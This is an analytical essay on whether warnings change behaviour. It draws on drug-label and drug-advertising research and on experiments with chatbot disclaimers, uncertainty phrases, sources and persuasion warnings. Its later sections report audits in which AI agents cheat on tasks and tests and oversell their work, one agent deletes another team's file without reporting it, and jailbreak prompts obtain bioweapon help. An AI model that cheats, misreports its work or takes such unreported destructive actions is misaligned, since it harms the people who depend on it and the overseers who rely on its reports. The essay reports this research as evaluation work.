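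Before letting a company sell a prescription drug over the counter, the FDA checks whether consumers can use it safely with only the label to guide them. Companies run comprehension studies, in which people answer questions about the label while holding it, and self-selection studies, in which people say whether the drug is right for them. In actual-use studies, people decide whether to buy the drug and then take it at home. Adam's Law will require similar tests of chatbots' safety features.

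People do well when asked about a single statement. In a study of the heartburn drug omeprazole, 95% understood that the dose was one tablet and 91% that they should take it for 14 days in a row. But when people decided for themselves whether to take it, 19% didn't meet all six conditions on the label, 21% didn't follow the recommended course, and 5% took too many doses.

The gap was much larger for lovastatin, a cholesterol drug. More than 90% of people understood what it treated, how much to take and how often, and about 90% understood the warnings, such as those about pregnancy and liver disease. In an actual-use study, 209 people believed they could start taking it immediately, but FDA reviewers found that only 3 of them were right on every condition, which included age, cholesterol level, risk factors, medical history and other medicines.

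Some of this gap comes from small losses adding up, as in Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument about disclosure. If people are 90% accurate on each of six conditions and their mistakes are independent, only 53% will get all six right. Lovastatin users did far worse, but they had to know facts about themselves, such as their cholesterol level, as well as the words on the label. Catlin and Brass point out that many such mistakes are harmless, because a small departure from the label often affects neither safety nor effectiveness. They also note that people in studies probably behave better than usual because they know someone is watching.

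People still make mistakes once a drug is on sale. One study found that 54% of people who bought a common type of heartburn drug didn't meet the conditions on its label. Another studied people who took medicines containing acetaminophen, which can damage the liver in high doses. Only about 24% knew both that their medicine contained it and that they shouldn't take two such products together. Those who didn't know this were more likely to depart from the directions, so understanding matters, but it isn't enough by itself.

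A parent who reads that an AI assistant is unreliable on some rashes would face a problem like the lovastatin user's. She could understand the warning and still not know whether it applied to her child, because she would first have to know what kind of rash the child had.

### What happens outside experiments

Almost all of this evidence comes from people answering questions about test materials. Studies of real prescriptions mostly examine whether advertising increases drug use. Sullivan and colleagues cite several in which more advertising was associated with more spending, more prescriptions and more requests for particular drugs. Schulz and colleagues describe a comparison of prescribing in the United States and Canada that found more advertising led to more requests and prescriptions. *Effect of illicit direct to consumer advertising* used a control group to study the use of three advertised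 drugs in Canada.

Like the statin research that HHS cites, these studies compare more advertising with less. None separates the effect of the risk statement from that of the rest of the advertisement, and none shows whether hearing about risks prevents unsuitable prescriptions or injuries. A researcher could compare prescriptions before and after November 2024, when companies had to start following the FDA's rule on clearer major statements, but perhaps no one has done so yet.

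The closest thing to a field test is an early study described in *Role of Information Anxiety and Information Load on Processing*, in which patients prescribed one of three types of drug received trial versions of the information leaflets now common with medicines. They didn't return more prescriptions or report more side effects. This is some evidence that risk information doesn't scare patients away from treatment they need, but it also gives little reason to expect such information to change what people do. The patients already had a prescription, however, so the study has little bearing on people who are deciding whether to ask for one.

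### If broadcast advertisements had to carry every risk

Under the FDA's plan to end adequate provision, the 23-second major statement in the Tulvexa commercial would grow to also cover the thirty rarer side effects. The experiments suggest that many viewers would then worry less about the serious infections and liver damage, because so many of the listed side effects would be milder.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Sivanathan and Kakkar added two or three minor effects to short lists, and adding thirty could dilute the serious risks much more. But rare side effects aren't always mild. If many of the thirty were grave, the Alzheimer's survey suggests that Tulvexa could seem more dangerous, as it should. The result would therefore depend on the mix of effects on each drug's label.

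Television companies could counter the dilution by showing the serious risks in larger or brighter type. Radio can't do this, and *FDA Prepares An 'Economically Significant' Change for Radio* (Coats, 2026) describes drug advertising as radio's top category. A narrator could read the serious risks first, but changing the order didn't help in print. None of these experiments tested a slower or graver voice.

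The effect on memory is harder to predict. Betts and colleagues' results favour a short list, whereas people who heard the longer Cymbalta commercial remembered more of the serious effects. That commercial was only three seconds longer, though, so the result is a poor guide to a list that could take ten minutes to read aloud. The lawyers and former officials who spoke to Eglovitch expected many consumers to find such advertisements hard to understand. The longer list would also leave out how likely each risk was and how well Tulvexa worked compared with other treatments, which is the information that improved choices in the facts-box trials.

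Any large change in behaviour would probably come from companies withdrawing their commercials, as critics of the plan expect. Prescriptions could then fall even if nobody learned anything from the longer list of risks. Some of the lost prescriptions would have been unnecessary, but others would have gone to people who needed treatment.

The full list would matter most to a viewer whose medical condition makes one of the thirty rarer effects dangerous. If the commercial still ran, she would have to catch that effect as the narrator read the list aloud. The shorter version that Betts and colleagues tested wouldn't name the effect, but it would tell her that Tulvexa had other risks, which would give her a reason to ask her doctor about them.

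## Whether warnings change how people use AI

Chatbot users see the warning and the advice on the same screen. Researchers can study how people respond to the two together more directly than they can study drug use, because they can deliberately give people wrong answers and count how many accept them.

Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin reviewed these experiments in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (June 2026). They distinguish between doubting an answer, checking it and relying on it, because someone can doubt an answer without checking it, or check it and still rely on a mistake. A parent who suspects that an assistant has misread her child's rash may be too tired to check, or may look at the wrong photographs and miss the mistake. All 18 studies in the review's main table examined reliance, but only six examined checking and two examined doubt. Researchers therefore often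 know whether a warning changed people's final answers without knowing why.

A warning can also make people reject correct answers, which researchers call underreliance. A useful warning has to reduce overreliance without causing much underreliance.

### Generic warnings

Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings, which are among the easiest for companies to add, had the weakest and most mixed effects.

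In October 2023, researchers in Germany asked 508 adults to imagine that a friend wanted advice about sunscreen containing nanoparticles. Everyone read the same conversation with an invented chatbot, which gave accurate information. Some first read a disclaimer saying that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be of poor quality. The disclaimer had no significant effect on how trustworthy people found the chatbot or how credible they found its information. It made the chatbot seem slightly less objective, but the difference was smaller than the minimum the researchers had decided in advance would matter. People's existing attitudes toward chatbots predicted their ratings far better than the disclaimer did.

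Many participants apparently didn't take in the disclaimer, since 55% failed a memory check about the chatbot's sources. But the results were similar when the researchers excluded those people, so inattention can't be the whole explanation. The experiment also measured only opinions. The chatbot's information was correct, so people who kept trusting it weren't making a mistake.

In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each written to fit two possible diagnoses. After choosing one, students read an explanation, supposedly from ChatGPT, of why the other was correct, and could then change their answer. One group saw ChatGPT's usual warning displayed prominently, and the other didn't. Students changed their diagnosis in 15.9% of cases with the warning and 15.3% without it.

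The title of the paper claims more than this result can support. The confidence interval includes both a halving and a doubling of the odds that a student would change her diagnosis. The students also had little overreliance to correct. They gave the advice about half the weight people typically give advice in such experiments, and Kıyak and colleagues suggest that the students' trust in ChatGPT was already so low that a warning couldn't reduce it much further. A parent with no medical training might start with more trust.

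People can also become more doubtful of AI without changing what they believe. Blanchard and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment by Spearing and others in which a message discrediting AI as a source lowered people's general trust in it. The message didn't significantly reduce the influence of particular AI-written false claims. A regulator who measured only scepticism would have counted the message as a success.

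Blanchard and colleagues point out that companies' marketing may also work against their warnings, because an advertisement that presents an assistant as reliable encourages people to treat its answers as already checked. None of the 18 studies in their table tested a risk statement inside an AI advertisement, where a fair-balance rule would put it.

### Warnings inside the answer

Two experiments found better results when the caution was part of the assistant's reply.

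The first study, *Disclosures & Disclaimers* by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, took place in a Canadian university course on databases in spring 2024. In an assignment for bonus marks, 199 students had access to a tutor built on GPT-4. They answered a difficult question alone and could then revise their answer with the tutor's help. For some of them, the tutor ended its replies with a caution such as "Remember to double-check your analysis for accuracy."

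The tutor often handled the question badly. After consulting it, students became more confident, but their scores fell by an average of 0.10 marks out of 1. Students who saw the caution lost 0.05 marks, while the others lost 0.14. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Students who saw the caution also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22, perhaps because they explained their questions more carefully.

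This is one of the few experiments in which people were doing real work of their own. Their comments also show a limit to what a warning can achieve, because many wanted the tutor to be reliable and didn't want to have to check it. One student hoped for a guarantee that "any mistakes are on [LLM Tutor] and not on me".

The second experiment, *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), compared a disclaimer with two more elaborate methods. In it, 400 Americans answered logic questions from the law-school admission test and estimated how many objects were in a photograph. They answered each question alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers chose the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common.

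One group saw the advice alone. Another saw it followed by a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". A third saw it with red or pink highlights where the model had been less certain of its wording. The last group had to work out the answer from an argument that implied it. The table shows what people did on the logic questions when the advice differed from their first answer.

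| What people saw | Followed good advice | Rejected bad advice | How many times likelier they were to follow good advice than bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| Advice with a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| Advice with uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
| Advice that implied the answer | 58% | 63% | 1.54 |

People who saw the advice alone could barely tell good from bad. They followed 66% of the good advice and 56% of the bad, a ratio of 1.17. The disclaimer, highlighting and implied answers all helped people reject bad advice, but highlighting and implied answers also seemed to make them reject more good advice. Only the disclaimer improved the ratio significantly.

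That result is hard to reconcile with the medical students' indifference to a similar sentence, and it may be partly luck. Its p-value was 0.04 in an experiment with several comparisons, and no method significantly improved the ratio on the estimation task. The disclaimer didn't significantly raise people's final scores on either task.

The estimation task gave clearer evidence that some methods cause underreliance. When the answer was only implied, the share of people who moved at all toward helpful advice fell from 91% to 67%. Highlighting reduced the share who almost completely adopted helpful advice from 47% to 30%. Making advice harder to use can therefore protect people from mistakes partly by making them give up on the advice.

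### Admitting uncertainty

A chatbot can also express doubt about a particular answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions in September 2023. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which got four of the questions right, and everyone could also search the internet. For one group, half of the AI answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal versions, such as "It's not clear, but it seems like".

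When the AI expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with it less often (74.8% of the time, down from 80.9%) and answered more questions correctly (72.8%, up from 63.9%). Impersonal expressions of doubt had smaller effects that weren't statistically significant. People without AI did at least as well as any other group, answering 74.2% correctly, so the expressions of doubt mostly undid harm that the unreliable AI had caused.

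The researchers had added these phrases at random, so they appeared as often on correct answers as on wrong ones. Within the first-person group, a doubtful phrase raised people's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the AI was right. If those rates held elsewhere, random doubt would improve overall accuracy only for an AI that was wrong more than about a quarter of the time:

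- Gain from wrong answers: 26% × 8.4 ≈ 2.2 points
- Loss from right answers: 74% × 3.0 ≈ 2.2 points

This rough estimate comes from an exploratory part of the study, and it treats every mistake as equally serious. It also leaves out any general caution the phrases produced. Still, it suggests that a highly accurate assistant shouldn't express doubt at random. Its developer would have to make it express doubt more often on answers that were likely to be wrong, which is difficult because language models' wrong answers are often worded confidently.

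Companies may also lose users if their AI products express uncertainty. People who saw the first-person phrases were less willing to use the system again, scoring 2.91 on a five-point scale compared with 3.25 for those who saw no expressions of uncertainty. This somewhat supports the argument that competition discourages voluntary warnings. But Kim and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, advised regulators against a blanket requirement to express uncertainty until there was more research, because small differences in wording mattered so much.

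### Making answers easier to check

A warning to check an answer doesn't give the user a way to check it. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether links to sources would help. In the study, 308 people received difficult factual questions with answers from an invented chatbot, Theta. Some answers came with an explanation, some with three links, some with both and some with neither.

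| What came with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

(People agreed with bare wrong answers more than with bare right ones because the researchers had deliberately chosen questions that most people get wrong.)

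Sources made people more likely to agree with correct answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones. Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta whether it was right or wrong. Chatbots normally explain their answers, so the last row is closest to ordinary use. In that row, agreement with wrong answers was only slightly lower than when people saw the answer alone. A law that required sources might therefore do less good than the 10-point improvement suggests.

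Sources also help only people who use them, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, participants who clicked were accurate 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, but those who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. They still usually gave the wrong answer, even though the linked pages were generally accurate.

Some explanations contained evidence that the answer was wrong. In one, the AI claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which makes the true share about half. People agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. So people sometimes catch errors without a warning, but usually only when the errors are visible in the answer.

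Whether people check a chatbot's answers may depend more on the person than on the answer. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) used a browser extension to record which pages 199 people visited while they answered six questions with a chatbot's help. Some people checked every answer and others checked none. Their existing trust in chatbots predicted their checking better than the properties of the answers did. A friendlier chatbot also led people to agree with more of its wrong answers. People who never check may therefore ignore a generic warning, and those who heed it may mostly be people who would have checked anyway.

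A targeted warning could help by telling people which answers to check. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short descriptions of where an AI system tends to fail. They wanted each description to be simple, cover a common or serious failure, and tell people when to distrust the system and what to do instead. According to Blanchard and colleagues, these descriptions helped people find errors and rely on the AI more appropriately in three kinds of task.

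In an invented example, a medical assistant's description might read: "I often mistake ringworm for eczema. If the rash forms a ring, show it to a pharmacist." Unlike "check important info", this tells the user what to look for and where to go. Blanchard and colleagues call such descriptions promising but the evidence limited. None of the studies they reviewed compared a risky subject with a safer one, so it isn't known whether people check medical answers more carefully simply because they are medical.

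Warnings about an AI's mistakes also don't address mistakes that arise in the conversation. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial by Bean and others in which 1,298 people used chatbots to work out what was wrong in written medical scenarios. The models identified relevant conditions 94.9% of the time when tested alone, but people using them did so less than 34.5% of the time, no better than people using their ordinary resources. Even with an accurate assistant, a parent may reach the wrong conclusion after leaving out the child's fever or misreading the reply.

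### A warning about persuasion

The most encouraging result comes from *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026), which reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their views on a political topic, mostly on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a conversation of at least three exchanges with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to change people's minds. It argued against the views of anyone with a clear position, and for a randomly chosen side with people near the middle.

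In the first experiment, 1,992 people discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1, which used either facts or emotional appeals. In the second, 1,216 people discussed one of 15 topics, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty, with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that chatbots can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, and can have motives beyond giving accurate information. The warning also said that chatbots "can be 'prompted' to persuade or manipulate" and may emphasise one side of an issue. In the second experiment, another group also learned which side the chatbot would take.

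Across both experiments, the warnings cut the change in people's views by 48.1% (95% confidence interval 36.8% to 59.5%). The general warning alone cut it by 45.9%. Telling people which side the chatbot would argue gave no detectable extra protection, so a company might not need to know this about a particular chatbot before warning its users.

The effect was small in absolute terms, at about 2 points on the 100-point scale. The first experiment gave a clear result on its own, but the general warning's effect in the second was borderline (p = 0.053). The 48% figure may also understate how well the warning worked. People with strong views often give a slightly milder answer the second time even if nobody has persuaded them, and the chatbot was pushing them in that direction. Some of the change the researchers measured may therefore not have been persuasion, in which case the warning blocked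 a larger share of the real persuasion.

General trust in AI didn't fall significantly. The estimated drop was 0.8 points out of 100, and a drop of more than about 2.4 points is unlikely given the confidence interval. By contrast, the message in Spearing's experiment reduced trust but did little about false claims.

### Why motive might matter more than error

Orchinik and Rand took their idea from older research on persuasion, which found that people resist more once they realise that someone is trying to persuade them. A person doesn't need to be an expert to use that knowledge, because she only has to remember that she is hearing one side and can then discount the arguments or think of counterarguments. But a person who reads that a chatbot makes mistakes has to find the mistake, often in a subject she asked about because she didn't understand it.

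People in the political experiments also already had opinions, on the death penalty for example, and could resist the chatbot by keeping them. A parent who asks what a rash is has no earlier answer to fall back on. The same problem may explain why warnings about an adviser's motives didn't help the students in Cain's unpublished experiment, who could tell that they should adjust a suggested figure but not by how much.

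The persuasion warning may also have contained information that was new to people. Regular users have often read that chatbots make mistakes, but fewer may have considered that someone could instruct a chatbot to persuade them.

These explanations are plausible but untested. The warning mentioned honest mistakes as well as motives, and no group read about mistakes alone, so the experiments can't separate the effects of the two. The experiments also measured opinions, such as those on the minimum wage, which can't be marked right or wrong the way answers to medical questions can. It therefore isn't clear that people who resisted were better off, since some may have resisted good arguments. Orchinik and Rand note that chatbots have talked people out of conspiracy theories, and that researchers still need to test whether a warning would interfere with such conversations.

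The warning was also accurate for everyone who read it, because every chatbot in the experiments was used to persuade people. On an ordinary assistant, it would also appear above recipes and spreadsheet formulas, where it would usually be irrelevant.

### What a single exposure cannot show

Participants in these political experiments saw the warning once, before one conversation. Someone who opens an assistant ten times a day would see a permanent warning 3,650 times a year. Repetition could weaken the warning, because people stop noticing text that never changes and learn from experience that the warning is usually unnecessary. If an assistant is right 95% of the time, a user who checks 20 answers will find about one mistake. She may reasonably decide that checking isn't worth the trouble, and then miss a serious mistake.

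A single session can't detect either process. It might also exaggerate the benefit of a new warning, because people pay attention to unfamiliar things, especially when researchers have put them in front of them. Bo, Wan and Anderson expect disclaimers to work best for new users or for tools people use only occasionally. Bo and colleagues also warn that the benefit to the database students could wear off.

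Habituation also complicates the null results. Most of the medical students in Kıyak's experiment had probably already seen ChatGPT's small print, including those in the group without the warning. The experiment therefore tested the effect of seeing a familiar sentence once more. It didn't compare a year of using ChatGPT with the sentence to a year of using it without, so it can't show that removing the sentence would make no difference.

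Such a comparison would need to follow people for weeks or months in their normal use of an assistant. It could show one group a permanent warning, another a warning only on risky questions, and a third none. It would then count how often each group opened a source or acted on a wrong answer, at the start and again at the end. Blanchard and colleagues found that field studies of such behaviour are rare. The database course, which covered a single assignment, may be the closest thing to one for disclaimers. Large AI companies are best placed to do the research, since they control what users see and could vary it at random. If they have done it, they don't appear to have published the results.

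Bo, Wan and Anderson suggest slowing habituation by varying the wording of the warning or showing it only when errors are especially likely. Both would be easier under a law that set a goal for warnings than under one that required the same sentence every time.

### Whether warnings do harm

A warning that nobody notices does little harm, but critics argue that reminders that a chatbot isn't human could hurt some of the people who notice them. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology, made this case in a February 2026 opinion paper, which UW-Milwaukee summarises in *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots could be harmful, researchers say*.

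Reminder laws such as New York's and California's are based on the assumption that people become less attached to a chatbot if they remember that it isn't human. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Some confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and therefore won't judge them or gossip. Confiding tends to increase attachment, so a reminder might make them more attached.

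They also worry that reminders could cause distress. A lonely person may take comfort from a chatbot but be sad that it isn't a person, and a reminder at a bad moment could make the sadness worse. Their most serious concern is that someone who sees the chatbot as living in another reality might think of suicide as a way to join it. A young person who died by suicide had expressed such a wish in a final message.

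The first part of this argument is better supported. Reminding users that they are talking to software is unlikely to change much if they already know it, and Laestadius and Campos-Castillo cite several studies which found that they do. The claim about distress is a reasonable hypothesis, but they offer no experiment comparing users who got reminders with users who didn't. The final message shows that the wish existed, but not that a reminder caused it. Their argument also applies mainly to people who knowingly seek out a chatbot for company, and less to a young child or a confused adult who believes the chatbot is a person.

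Laestadius and Campos-Castillo call for research into when companies should send reminders and when they should pause them, rather than for abolishing them. They suspect that reminders are riskiest when a user is lonely and the conversation is emotional. Oduro, by contrast, proposes fuller reminders during emotionally heavy exchanges. The timing is still untested, and a reminder required by law every three hours could interrupt a user in crisis as easily as one chatting about football.

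The claim that disclaimers make people trust AI more has much weaker support. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) collected 378 sets of ratings from 52 people on short passages about finance, health and AI. Each passage had either no disclaimer or one in small type, in bold or in a banner at the top. Some participants commented that a disclaimer made an AI system seem honest or aware of its limits, and one reported more confidence as a result. Todkar calls this a "transparency paradox".

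The paradox rests on those comments, and the ratings provide little support for it. The position of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people felt it had influenced them. People who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost the same as the 3.26 for a banner, so the question can't have measured influence very well. Most participants were men, and most had a master's degree. In the much larger German experiment, the disclaimer did not significantly raise or lower trust.

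Underreliance is a better-documented harm, because people made less use of helpful advice in the experiments with highlighted words and implied answers. It would matter most when the assistant is right and the alternative is worse. For example, a parent without easy access to a doctor might read a strong warning, dismiss a correct suggestion that her child needs urgent care, and wait until morning.

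## Whether AI risks can be stated as precisely as drug risks

A parent who asks an AI assistant about a rash could judge its answer much better if she knew how often it misidentified rashes. Drug companies have figures like this from clinical trials. A law could require similar figures from AI companies only if someone can count AI failures in a comparable way.

### What stands behind a drug's numbers

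Suppose the maker of Tulvexa, the invented eczema drug, recruits 1,000 adults with moderate to severe eczema. It gives half, chosen at random, the drug and the other half a placebo. After 16 weeks, doctors find liver damage in 15 people on Tulvexa and 5 on the placebo. The rates are 3% and 1%, so the drug seems to cause liver damage in about 2 in every 100 patients. That figure applies to a known type of patient, dose and length of treatment, and someone who starts Tulvexa next year will get the same tablet.

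No US or EU law appears to require a trial like this for a general-purpose assistant, and one would be hard to design for a product with so many uses. Assistants also change quickly. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested how reliably 18 AI models answer easy questions. The team, all at Google, used Gemini 3.5 Flash in the summer to help choose the questions. By the main test, Google had retired that model and was sending its requests to Gemini 3.6 Flash. A facts box for the older model would have been out of date within months.

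AI assistants also have something like a dose, because many models can be set to work longer on a question before answering. Gemini 4 Carbon met the team's standard for consistency on 80.5% of question groups at its high setting and 63.1% at its low setting. A label that gave only the higher figure would mislead anyone who used the low setting.

AI does have one advantage over drugs, which is that testing it is cheap and puts no patient at risk. By a common rule of thumb, if a harm never occurs in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3/*n*. The median new drug in the study that Public Citizen cites reached the market on trials with 467 participants, so a harm that none of them suffered could still strike as many as 1 patient in 156. Kelly and colleagues collected 3,264 answers from each model. An error that never appeared in that many independent answers would probably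 have a rate below 1 in 1,088. (Their answers weren't fully independent, because they asked each question six times.)

A company can measure an AI product's failure rate very precisely on its test questions, but that rate can still be wrong for a user who asks different questions.

Some feared AI harms have no earlier cases to count, so nobody can calculate a rate for them the way doctors can for liver damage. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, puts the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, but this is a personal judgement.

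### A facts box for three AI models

Published tests are now good enough to fill part of an AI facts box. Some of the figures below come from *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. One of its tests measures how often AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, cheat on ordinary work. The test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, and Gray Swan repeats each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

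The accuracy figures come from Kelly and colleagues, who wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model counts as consistent on a group only if it answers all four questions correctly on four tries each, for a total of 16 correct answers.

| What the test measured | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Fable 5.2 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
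|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions answered correctly on one try | 97.8% | 93.4% | 87.1% |
| Groups of easy questions answered correctly all 16 times | 92.4% | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| The same, for groups that test vision | 90.2% | 62.4% | 42.0% |
| Runs in which an agent cheated | 0.8% | 4.1% | 62.8% |
| Rashes misread, by skin type | No standard figure | No standard figure | No standard figure |
| Users harmed by acting on a wrong answer | No standard figure | No standard figure | No standard figure |
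| Chance of contributing to a catastrophe | No base rate | No base rate | No base rate |

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it announced that the model had scored 74.2% using software tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of very difficult questions from many academic fields. The model was consistent on only 73.7% of the easy groups, but a buyer who saw the announcement might reasonably assume that it never miscounts mugs. The two percentages measure different things and are close by coincidence, and an advertisement is far more likely to include the score on hard questions.

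The pattern holds for the best models too. The top five answered 96% to 98% of the easy questions correctly on a single try, but when they had to be right every time, their average fell to 86%. Some drop is inevitable because small error rates compound. If Fable 5.2's mistakes had come at random, it would have given 16 correct answers in a row only about a third of the time (0.934<sup>16</sup> ≈ 0.34). It did much better because its mistakes clustered on particular questions.

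Targeted warnings depend on failures being predictable, so clustering helps. But Kelly and colleagues also found that a model's failure on one question only weakly predicts failure on the other three in its group. A warning can therefore name a broad area of weakness but probably not the exact question that will go wrong. Vision is the clearest such area, accounting for 73% of wrong answers. This matters to a parent with a photograph of a rash, but the tests involved tasks such as counting objects and reading signs, so the 62.4% in the table is not an estimate of performance on rashes.

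The rows she most needs are empty. Someone could fill the row on rashes by running a test with suitable photographs. To fill the row on harm, researchers would have to follow real users after the product's release, as regulators try to do with drugs. The row on catastrophe is the hardest to fill, and the best available substitute is to measure something earlier in the chain of events that could lead to one. Gray Swan tests how often prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards obtain help with biological weapons. When given a single attempt, such prompts succeeded 2.9% of the time with GPT-6.2 Astra and 6.2% with Gemini 4 Neon. Readers can use these figures to compare companies, but not to calculate the chance that somebody builds a weapon.

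The table also has no column for what happens without AI, which a drug facts box needs. Kelly and colleagues did ask people to answer one question from each group, and individuals got 90.8% right, which is worse than GPT-6.2 Astra did on a single try. But the team had dropped any group whose first question fewer than three of four people could answer. Across all the candidate questions, people got 80.3% right. The team had also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong. Both choices make the models look worse relative to people, so subtracting one score from the other would not show what a person gains or loses by using a model.

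### Why a test rate is not the rate a user will meet

Choosing questions that models have failed is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but it is a little like measuring a drug's side effects only in patients who have reacted badly to a similar drug. The models would presumably do better on a random sample of easy questions than they do in the table.

Gray Swan's cheating rates need similar care. A scenario can reveal cheating only if it offers a shortcut, and many everyday tasks may not offer one. An average over 25 scenarios also doesn't show how the cheating is spread. A model that cheated every time in one scenario and never in the others would score 4%, and so would a model that cheated on one run in 25 in every scenario. A company could avoid the first model's problem by not using it for one kind of task, but it would have to check all of the second model's work. Gray Swan publishes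 results for each environment, so a careful buyer could find this information, but a one-line disclosure would leave it out. The margins of error are also wide. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

Reported cheating rates depend on which models are tested, how cheating is detected, and what the tester divides by. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) compares audits of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. NIST, the US standards agency, found cheating in 0.3% of all logs, while another audit found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis ran 22 models on 23 of the exercises and found that 37.1% of their passes involved cheating. The audits covered different models and used different detection methods, so none is necessarily wrong. NIST describes its results as detections by its current tool "rather than an absolute claim about the behavior of any model".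 A company required to disclose "its cheating rate" could choose any of the three methods.

The UK's AI Security Institute points out in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that undetected cheating can also inflate headline scores. A model may appear to have a skill when it has only exploited a flaw in the test. The models that Kouremetis tested passed 41.5% of the exercises on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating.

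Results from one tester don't carry over to another. In the institute's own hacking tests, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated 14.1% of the time and Claude 4.7 Opus 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. A buyer using those figures would have preferred the Anthropic model, but in Gray Swan's tests of newer models, OpenAI models had the four lowest cheating rates.

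Records of real use should be more relevant than any staged test. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) used an automated judge to look for severe "overselling" in 8,600 real sessions with coding agents, such as an agent reporting that it had converted a set of tests when it had deleted one of them. The judge found this in 1.8% of sessions from a public dataset but only 0.1% of sessions at Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study. Zhang also cautions against using this evidence to compare models, because they worked on different tasks for different people. A drug trial avoids that problem by assigning people at random. A good label would therefore need both controlled and realistic evidence, but AI evidence tends to be only one or the other.

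Even within one kind of test, an AI's surroundings can greatly change how often it cheats. When Kouremetis added instructions against cheating, the strictest version cut the rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though some of the instructions increased cheating in four models. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) put AI agents into networks of 256, where they could see their neighbours' work. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A label could accurately state either number, but a customer wouldn't know which one applied to her office.

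### How boilerplate forms

If a law required AI companies to state their products' main risks but settled none of these questions, a company's lawyer would have to write one text for an assistant that people use for recipes, contracts and drug doses. "May produce inaccurate information" is true of all three uses, but the lawyer would probably leave out "Misreads one in five photographs of eczema on dark skin" because it is irrelevant to most users.

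Legal risk also pushes companies toward vague warnings. A specific figure could help an injured customer prove that the company knew about the danger, and it could become false when the next version came out, while a vague sentence stays true whatever the product does. The company might still accept the risk if a more informative warning won it customers, but few people compare chatbots' warnings. These incentives lead to boilerplate, text that could appear unchanged on a competitor's product.

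Drug companies have much the same incentives, but the FDA makes them name specific risks and can check what they write against the label.

### Risk factors in company filings

Securities law is a good test of whether a general duty to state risks can avoid boilerplate. Companies that sell shares to the US public must list the main risks to investors, known as risk factors, and most have had to include them in their annual reports since 2005. Readers of these reports have money at stake, and some use software to compare filings. If boilerplate is common even in these reports, a similar duty would probably serve chatbot users less well.

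The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share sales, has tried hard to keep companies from listing risks that could apply to any company. Its rules discourage them, and since 2020 have required companies to put them at the end under a separate heading. But companies have reasons to write long lists. A 1995 law protects many of their forecasts from lawsuits if "meaningful cautionary statements" accompany them. Courts don't accept pure boilerplate as meaningful, but companies can be sued for omitting a risk, and including an unnecessary one adds only a paragraph.

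Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured how specific these lists are in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016). They used software to calculate what share of the words in the risk section were names of people, places and organisations, dates, percentages or sums of money. The stock market reacted more strongly to annual reports with more specific risk factors, and analysts were better able to assess those companies' risks. This is a correlation, and companies that write specifically may differ in other ways, but it suggests that professional readers use the details when they get them.

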